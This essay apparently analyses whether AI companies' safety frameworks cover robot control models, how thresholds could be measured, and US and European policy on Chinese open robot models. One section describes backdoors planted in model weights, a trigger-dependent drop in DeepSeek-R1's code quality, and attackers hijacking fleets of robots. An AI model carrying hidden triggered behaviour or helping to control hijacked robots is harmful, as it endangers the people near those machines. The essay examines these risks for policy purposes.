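Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields such as "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself". The concern is that a model might design much better robots and upset the balance of power between countries. A model that merely controls a robot would not reach this threshold. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research.

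OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering physical action. A model reaches its "Critical" biological threshold if, once connected to equipment, it could make a dangerous agent from start to finish "without human intervention". A general model that ran robot arms in a laboratory might qualify. A robot control policy that handled pipettes reliably would do some of the laboratory work that still hinders people trying to make poisons. This is probably the most direct way robot skill could lead to mass casualties, but OpenAI's threshold applies only to its own models.

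Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* presents its three areas as a current focus, and Meta says it is also preparing for powerful capabilities "in other domains".

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the four. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds.

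OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets newer legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it too has none for robots. The Code, like the AI Act's other rules for general-purpose models, might not apply to a robot policy such as π0, which outputs only movements.

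Most companies that publish robot weights may have no safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have one. The list includes NVIDIA, for its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, but not Physical Intelligence, Hugging Face, Runway or Figure. METR compiled the list before February 2026, so any of these four could have published a framework since.

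### How Google's framework applies to its robot models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to "frontier" models, which have broad abilities and come close to or exceed Google's other models in general reasoning. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 outputs only movements, so it probably doesn't qualify. A larger robot model built on Gemini is harder to classify. Google treats versions that share most of their original training as the same model, and checks new versions for meaningful new abilities. As the rules are written, though, the ability to control a humanoid would matter only if it brought the model closer to one of the dangers listed in the framework.

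Google considers a model that reaches none of its framework's thresholds to pose "an acceptable level of risk" for release. The framework would therefore not stop Google from publishing a very capable action policy, provided the policy did not help with weapons, hacking or the other named dangers. Google handles less severe risks through its wider safety practices, which include the internal review of Gemini Robotics.

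Google can also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. This version of the framework came after the first On-Device model but before On-Device 2 and Gemini Robotics 2.5. Both later models went only to approved users, so Google could have used the exception for either. It could hardly use it for a public download, so restricting access may reduce the testing Google has to do as well as the risk.

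The omission matters more for Google's general models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons and hacking and includes tests by outsiders. Argon has the highest score on the RoboLab-120 robot benchmark, but the framework gave Google no reason to examine what someone could do with that ability.

### Reasons for leaving robots out

Developers wrote these frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If each robot gravely injured five people before someone stopped it, an attacker would need 400 robots to injure 2,000. Anyone who could buy, transport and prepare 400 humanoids without attracting attention could probably do as much damage more simply.

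OpenAI monitors an ability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The table applies them to a downloadable action policy.

| OpenAI's criterion | Action policies today |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Weak for one robot, stronger for a large fleet that shares a hacked or backdoored policy |
| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Partly, since robot benchmarks exist but mostly measure household and factory tasks |
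| Severe: thousands of casualties or comparable damage | No, with the robots one attacker could obtain |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost, or for that attacker, with the tools of 2021 | Mostly no, because remote control and drones already existed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: nobody could prevent or repair the harm in time | Yes, for serious injuries |

By these criteria, OpenAI is right not to give robot control the same status as biological weapons. It treated persuasion similarly in 2025, dropping the category because the harms didn't fit its definition of severe.

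Hardware is a further obstacle for attackers. When OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier in 2025, it cited the secrecy of the necessary knowledge and "significant physical barriers", such as access to fissile material. A robot is much easier to get than fissile material, but an attacker still has to obtain one and bring it close to the victim.

Existing safety law also covers robots, at least when a company sells them. An inspector can examine a packing robot and order changes to it, but a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus has no machine to inspect. This argument works better for accidents than for attacks, because someone who builds a robot at home to hurt a neighbour won't have it certified.

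A longer list of dangers could also take attention away from the worst ones. OpenAI gives this as its reason for defining severe harm narrowly, and Anthropic wants its policy to focus on catastrophic risks rather than cover every obligation it has.

Together these arguments justify the omission for a model like π0, which usually fails when someone moves the camera. But they depend on robots being scarce and their control policies being unreliable, and both conditions are likely to change.

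### The case for a threshold

General-purpose models now control robots, so the companies with safety frameworks are in effect robot developers too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can paint with a cheap robot arm. It is also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

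That combination weakens the argument about hardware. An attacker who can't buy 400 robots might break into 400 that other people own, and the model that found the security flaw could also help control them. Astra still controls a robot arm far too slowly to chase anyone with it, and OpenAI added safeguards against hacking before release. But a company that tests hacking and robot control separately, or doesn't test robot control at all, could miss what a model can do with both.

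The main reason to set a threshold early for open weights is that nobody can recall a released model. Existing frameworks have some of the necessary rules. OpenAI lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new review, and recommends fine-tuning a model during testing if outsiders will be able to fine-tune it too.

A robot threshold could also rank below the one for biological weapons. OpenAI has "Research Categories" for abilities that don't meet its five criteria but deserve study, and these now include nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and said it might add more. It also has a threshold for harmful manipulation that it calls exploratory, because research on the subject is at an early stage. Robot control would fit any of these lower tiers, and adding it now would require little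 beyond the testing.

### What a threshold could measure

A score on a benchmark like RoboLab-120 would make a poor threshold, because success at simulated tidying is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a real robot in an unfamiliar building.

A better approach might be to follow OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares a novice who has the model with one who doesn't. For robots, the novice without the model would still have a remote control, ordinary programming tools and perhaps a drone. Anthropic made a similar comparison in Project Fetch, giving Claude to one of two teams working with a robot dog. To get a reliable result, a developer would need many more teams and participants who don't work in AI.

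The test should use robots that the model hasn't seen in training, because an attacker would have to use whatever robot was available. Physical Intelligence warned that some of its π0 checkpoints were sensitive to the exact robot set-up, so a regulator might learn little about other machines from a high score on the company's own arms.

Five demonstrations per task were enough to make GR00T 2 reliable in NVIDIA's tests. A developer that tested only the published weights would therefore underestimate what a downloader could achieve in an afternoon. The test should include further training within a fixed budget, such as 20 demonstrations and a day of computing on one graphics card.

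The number of robots one person can run at once may be the most informative measure, since the advantage of a learned control policy over remote control is that one person can run more robots.

A developer could combine these measures into one threshold. For example, a model would reach it if people without robotics training could use the model, in one weekend, to get five robots of an unfamiliar make to find a particular mannequin in a building and hand it a parcel. One person would supervise all five robots and could step in on at most one attempt in twenty. NVIDIA's figures don't show whether GR00T 2 could reach this threshold, because the company tested it on single tasks, not on a search through a building. The numbers in this example are arbitrary, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

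The main difficulty is that a hospital would also want to buy a robot that passed the test in this example. A developer can block a chatbot from helping to make a pathogen while affecting few honest users, because few of them need that help. But finding a person and handing them something is much of what a useful robot does, so if developers had to withhold every model with this ability, they would withhold the best ones.

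A robot threshold should therefore lead to milder measures than a biological one. The developer could offer the model through a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, and train it to refuse plainly hazardous tasks. The developer could also publish the results of hostile fine-tuning, so that robot makers would know what to defend against. Only a much higher threshold, such as the ability to let one person direct hundreds of robots, would justify keeping the weights private indefinitely.

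It is less clear who would adopt such a rule. Of the companies behind π0, SmolVLA, GR00T, Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action, only NVIDIA is on METR's list. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic added a robot threshold, it would bind three companies that don't publish the weights of robot policies. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar problem with some of its existing safeguards, which are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

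NVIDIA could make the most difference by adding a threshold to its framework before it publishes GR00T 2. Hugging Face could ask large developers for test results when they upload a robot model. Smaller teams might need an exemption, as Anthropic suggests for AI developers generally, because a university group sharing a control policy for one cheap robot arm can't afford to recruit dozens of novices for tests first.

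## Chinese open releases and Western security concerns

Even if Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA all adopted a robot threshold, it would not bind Xiaomi. The Beijing company, best known for phones and electric cars, released two action policies for download in 2026. That same year, American officials and legislators tried to keep Chinese robots out of the country. Their measures nearly all apply to machines, and an American company can still download and run a Chinese model.

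### The models and their terms

Xiaomi-Robotics-0, released on 12 February 2026, has 4.7 billion parameters, somewhat more than π0. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports that the model computes its next movements while the robot is still carrying out the previous ones. It also prioritises the newest camera images, so that the robot reacts sooner when something changes. In tests, a two-armed robot took apart block structures and folded towels. Mixpeek's *Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Pretrain* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows companies to sell products that use the model.

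Xiaomi announced the successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in July and released it openly on 5 August. The first round of training used more than 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI devices, handheld grippers with cameras that let a person record a task without a robot. This was about ten times as much data as π0 had. A second round used more than 10,000 hours of data from different kinds of robot. TechNode reported that the release included code for further training on real robots, for deployment and for benchmark tests.

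Physical Intelligence warned that π0 might not work for everyone, whereas Xiaomi (2026) calls its model "ready-to-use", which could encourage buyers to skip the testing that any new robot needs. The earlier Apache licence is a reason to expect similar terms for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, but NVIDIA changed GR00T's terms between versions, so companies should read the licence that comes with the weights.

AgiBot, a Shanghai humanoid maker, chose stricter terms. It announced its GO-1 model in March 2025 and later published the weights under a Creative Commons licence that allows academic study but forbids commercial use. The first GR00T models also barred commercial use. Anyone who shares an adapted version of GO-1 must use the same licence.

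Unitree, which makes robot dogs and humanoids in Hangzhou, published the world action model UnifoLM-WMA-0 in September 2025 and the vision-language-action model UnifoLM-VLA-0 in early 2026. Xiaomi has also openly released a 38-billion-parameter model, Xiaomi-Robotics-U0. According to Xiaomi, it generates pictures and video of robot scenes and does not control a robot.

### Reasons for openness

Xiaomi presents its work mainly as research. It argues that robotics lags behind language and vision because good data is scarce, and that little was known about what robots could do after very large-scale training. Publishing the model lets others check its findings. Xiaomi also sells hardware, so like NVIDIA it can benefit from giving a model away.

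The Chinese government more openly presents open release as a way to gain influence. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for an open-source ecosystem open to the whole world and for Chinese projects with international reach. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source contributions. Runway and NVIDIA make much the same argument for the United States, that people who build on a country's models are likely to stay with its tools.

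That policy could change if Beijing limits foreign access to its most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered doing.

### Robots that send data home or obey strangers

American politicians often speak of "Chinese robots" as a single danger. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said they "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage" (Ripon Advance, *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, 2026). His claim concerns what a robot's own software does with its network connection, and decent evidence supports part of it.

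In 2025 security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that its owners hadn't been told about. Unitree called this a security vulnerability. Later that year the pair described a flaw in the way several newer Unitree robots, including humanoids, connect to Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could in principle then infect others nearby. The Spanish firm Alias Robotics found that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user.

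None of these weaknesses was in released weights, so a laboratory that replaced Unitree's policy with π0 would still have the same Bluetooth flaw and background programs. The findings also don't prove intent, since careless engineering could explain the Bluetooth flaw. The harm to a victim would be much the same either way.

The US government justifies its restrictions partly by pointing to a similar incident. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that officials cited a security flaw, found in 2026, through which outsiders could get at the camera images and floor plans of thousands of robots in people's homes.

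### Hidden behaviour in the weights

The weights themselves could also contain a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only in response to a trigger. The BadVLA experiment is good evidence that this is possible. It would be hard to show that a particular developer had done it, because a tester would have to come across the right trigger.

The closest evidence about a Chinese model concerns a language model, DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a normal benchmark wouldn't reveal this drop in quality.

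A backdoor planted in model weights looks like an awkward weapon for a foreign government. It would have to survive fine-tuning on a robot the developer has never seen, and someone would then have to show the trigger to the robot's cameras or include it in the instructions. Making the robot fail would be easier than making it attack a chosen person. A remote-access flaw in a networked robot gives an intruder more control without any of this preparation.

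The code that comes with a model is a more ordinary risk. Mixpeek's tags for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 include "safetensors", a file format that holds only numbers, and "custom_code", which means users run Xiaomi's own program to load the model. A malicious program of that kind could read files or open a network connection as soon as it runs. But a programmer can read the code first, or run it on a machine with no network connection. The same precautions make sense for a checkpoint from an unknown developer in any country, including the United States.

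### Depending on a rival's models

Depending on Chinese models would be a problem even if every one were trustworthy and secure. A company that has built its products on Chinese weights could find that the next version is closed or costs money, or that its own government has banned it.

Some of this dependence already exists in GR00T N1.7, the first robot policy that NVIDIA cleared for commercial use. NVIDIA made the policy's vision-language component, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, by further training Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

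This gives Alibaba little power over NVIDIA. NVIDIA can keep using its copy and could build its next model on another base, though switching would take some work. A robot maker in Munich would see a repeat of the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's hosted models in June as a more immediate danger than Alibaba refusing to publish its next model.

Chinese hardware is harder to replace than Chinese model weights, because a company can download another policy but has to buy or build motors and gearboxes. China has roughly 85 per cent of the world market for humanoid robots, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

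### The FCC's ban

The FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List on 28 July 2026. Equipment on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need for import or sale in the United States. The government bodies behind the decision warned that hostile actors could spy on Americans through such robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". The Chinese government called the measure protectionist.

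The ban covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, operate at a distance from a person, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. The software includes "firmware and AI or machine-learning model weights", whether it runs on the robot or remotely, according to the definition reproduced in Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

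The rule mentions weights only as one of the parts that make a machine an advanced robot. Whether the robot is banned depends not on where its weights come from but on the Buy American standard, which requires that it be manufactured in the United States and that American components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost, or 75 per cent from 2029. Suppose a humanoid assembled in Ohio contains $20,000 of components, $12,000 of them American. At 60 per cent, it counts as foreign-produced even if it runs Praxis-1. With $14,000 of American components, it would pass the current threshold even if it ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

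The ban treats components from allied countries as foreign, so a new German delivery robot is banned, like a Chinese one, unless the Pentagon approves it. The ban exempts fixed industrial arms, which make up much of the equipment people run open policies on today, but it covers an arm on a wheeled base.

According to Sidley, a company asking the Pentagon for an exception must state where the robot's design and onboard software come from, so officials could count Chinese model weights against a robot from Japan. The maker of a robot that passes the domestic test needs no exception, so officials couldn't use this process to object to the robot's weights.

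The ban also doesn't cover models the FCC had already authorised. Companies can still import and sell them, and owners can keep the robots they bought. If the Unitree robots with known flaws are among the authorised models, the ban does nothing to remove them. It could have made them less safe, because equipment on the list normally can't receive software changes. But on the same day, the FCC issued a waiver that allows security patches and some other updates until at least January 2029. It is unclear whether the waiver covers a new control policy that teaches an old robot a new job.

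Researchers may still be able to import unauthorised robots under existing exceptions. Wiley notes that the agency has proposed cutting the limit from 4,000 units to 40, which would be enough for most laboratories but not for a large fleet trial.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would go further against China in particular, though mostly for government buyers.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Model weights |
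|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Introduced March 2026 | Federal purchase and use of ground robots made by companies from adversary countries | Not mentioned |
| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Introduced 3 June 2026 | Humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries, after a security review | Aimed at communications equipment and services |
| Defence bill, H.R. 8800, section 163 | Passed the House 22 July 2026 | Pentagon purchases of humanoids from adversary countries | Aimed at complete robots |
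| FCC listing | In force since 28 July 2026 | New foreign-made mobile robots of any nationality | Part of the definition, but their origin doesn't matter |

The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) defines a robot system as the machine, its payload and any external device that controls it, so a federal agency could comply by buying an American robot and installing Chinese weights. The bill would also bar the use of federal grants to buy or operate the banned robots, so a university laboratory could lose the use of its Unitree humanoid for federally funded work. Four departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, could get an exemption in the national interest if the robot can no longer exchange data with the foreign company and poses no cybersecurity risk. This is a sensible test for spying and remote control, but it would not address behaviour already planted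 in the weights.

The GUARD Act would automatically add any robot that the security agencies hadn't reviewed within a year to the Covered List, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*. The FCC's broader ban has made much of this proposal redundant for new models.

Accounts of the defence bill differ. South China Morning Post reported in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots* that section 163 restricts only military purchases, not commercial sales. The House Select Committee on China said in *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* that the bill also requires the Pentagon to start deciding whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. Both can be right, since that requirement may be in another section. In *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to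 Covered List* (2026), Cleary Trade Watch expects section 163 to have a limited practical effect because the Pentagon's purchases are already restricted.

If Congress wanted to restrict model weights, it could use the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars as a precedent. That rule bans certain software with ties to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. But it exempts open-source software whose readable source code is public, and it is debatable whether a weights file meets that description.

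### Europe

The main European laws on robots apply to products from any country. The Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, puts the same duties on Unitree as on a German manufacturer. Data-protection law limits the transfer of personal data to China. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for such transfers, and a home robot that sent video of a family to China could raise the same issue.

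In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers from high-risk countries in critical sectors. This is closer to the American approach, but it mainly covers equipment and suppliers. It would not obviously affect a Dutch company that runs a downloaded Chinese robot policy on an offline machine and so sends no data to anyone.

### Whether to restrict Chinese models or Western ones

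A general ban on Chinese weights would be even harder to define than to enforce. Officials would have to decide whether GR00T N1.7 counts as Chinese because it derives from Qwen. If it doesn't count, a developer could avoid the ban by training a Chinese model a little further and renaming it. A ban limited to military bases and power stations would be easier to justify, because an inspector could ask the operator for a record of which checkpoint each robot runs and what that checkpoint was derived from.

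The opposite proposal is to stop giving Western models to rivals. The best argument for it is that if Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, they have the most robots on which to run a free GR00T 2, so NVIDIA's release could help Unitree more than any American start-up. The argument is stronger for data than for weights. Xiaomi writes that data scarcity has "capped how far policy models could scale", and NVIDIA has already published 100,000 hours of human video that anyone can train on.

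But Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours of data itself. Withholding Praxis-1 or GR00T 2 might delay a company like that by some months, while a robot maker in Brazil or Poland that lost access to Western weights could use Xiaomi's instead, which would increase the use of Chinese models. Restricting weights would make more sense if they provided an ability that Chinese developers clearly lacked and couldn't soon reproduce, but nobody has shown that today's open robot policies provide one.

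NVIDIA takes the other side and presents open models as a way to advance American leadership. This is a fairly convincing answer to concerns about dependence on Chinese models, because a company that can download a good American robot policy has less reason to build on a Chinese one. But it works only while the American models stay open and competitive. Physical Intelligence has published nothing newer than π0.5, and the GR00T 2 weights don't appear to have been released yet.

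Open American weights do much less to address spying, because they can't repair the Wi-Fi flaw in a Unitree robot. They may reduce the worry about planted behaviour, mainly because an American customer can sue NVIDIA and American prosecutors can investigate the company. However, they are no easier to inspect for it than Chinese weights.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* would combine the two approaches. It supports the FCC's ban as both security policy and industrial policy, arguing that a protected market would let American manufacturers build "secure, affordable, and open robot platforms". The ban favours domestic production, because foreign companies that want an exception must promise American factory space, jobs and investment. But it doesn't require the protected manufacturers to make their platforms open or affordable, and they may see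 less need to do so if they no longer have to compete with Unitree on price.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

For privacy, where a model runs usually matters more than which country it comes from. The table compares four mobile robots, assuming that each is a new design and that "American-made" means it passes the domestic test.

| Robot and model | Who could see the camera images | Who could change the policy later | Barred by the FCC without an exception? |
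|---|---|---|---|
| American-made robot running Xiaomi's weights offline | The owner | The owner | No |
| American-made robot using a hosted American policy | The owner and the host | The host | No |
| German robot running GR00T on board | The owner, and the maker if the robot reports to it | The owner, and perhaps the maker | Yes |
| Unitree robot running π0 on board | The owner, and Unitree or an intruder if the robot is online | The owner, and anyone who takes over the robot | Yes |

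The first robot would send no video to Beijing or Silicon Valley, and the FCC would allow it. Its remaining risk is in the weights and any code that came with them.

A good host has advantages too, because it can correct a dangerous fault for every customer at once and notice when the same failure has happened in ten warehouses. With downloaded weights, each owner has to hear about the fault and install the fix, and those who keep their robots offline for security will be among the last to do so. A hosted service run from China would combine the weaknesses of both arrangements for a Western customer, since video would leave the building and the provider could change the robot's control policy without the customer knowing. An American-made robot that used such a service would still pass the FCC's test.
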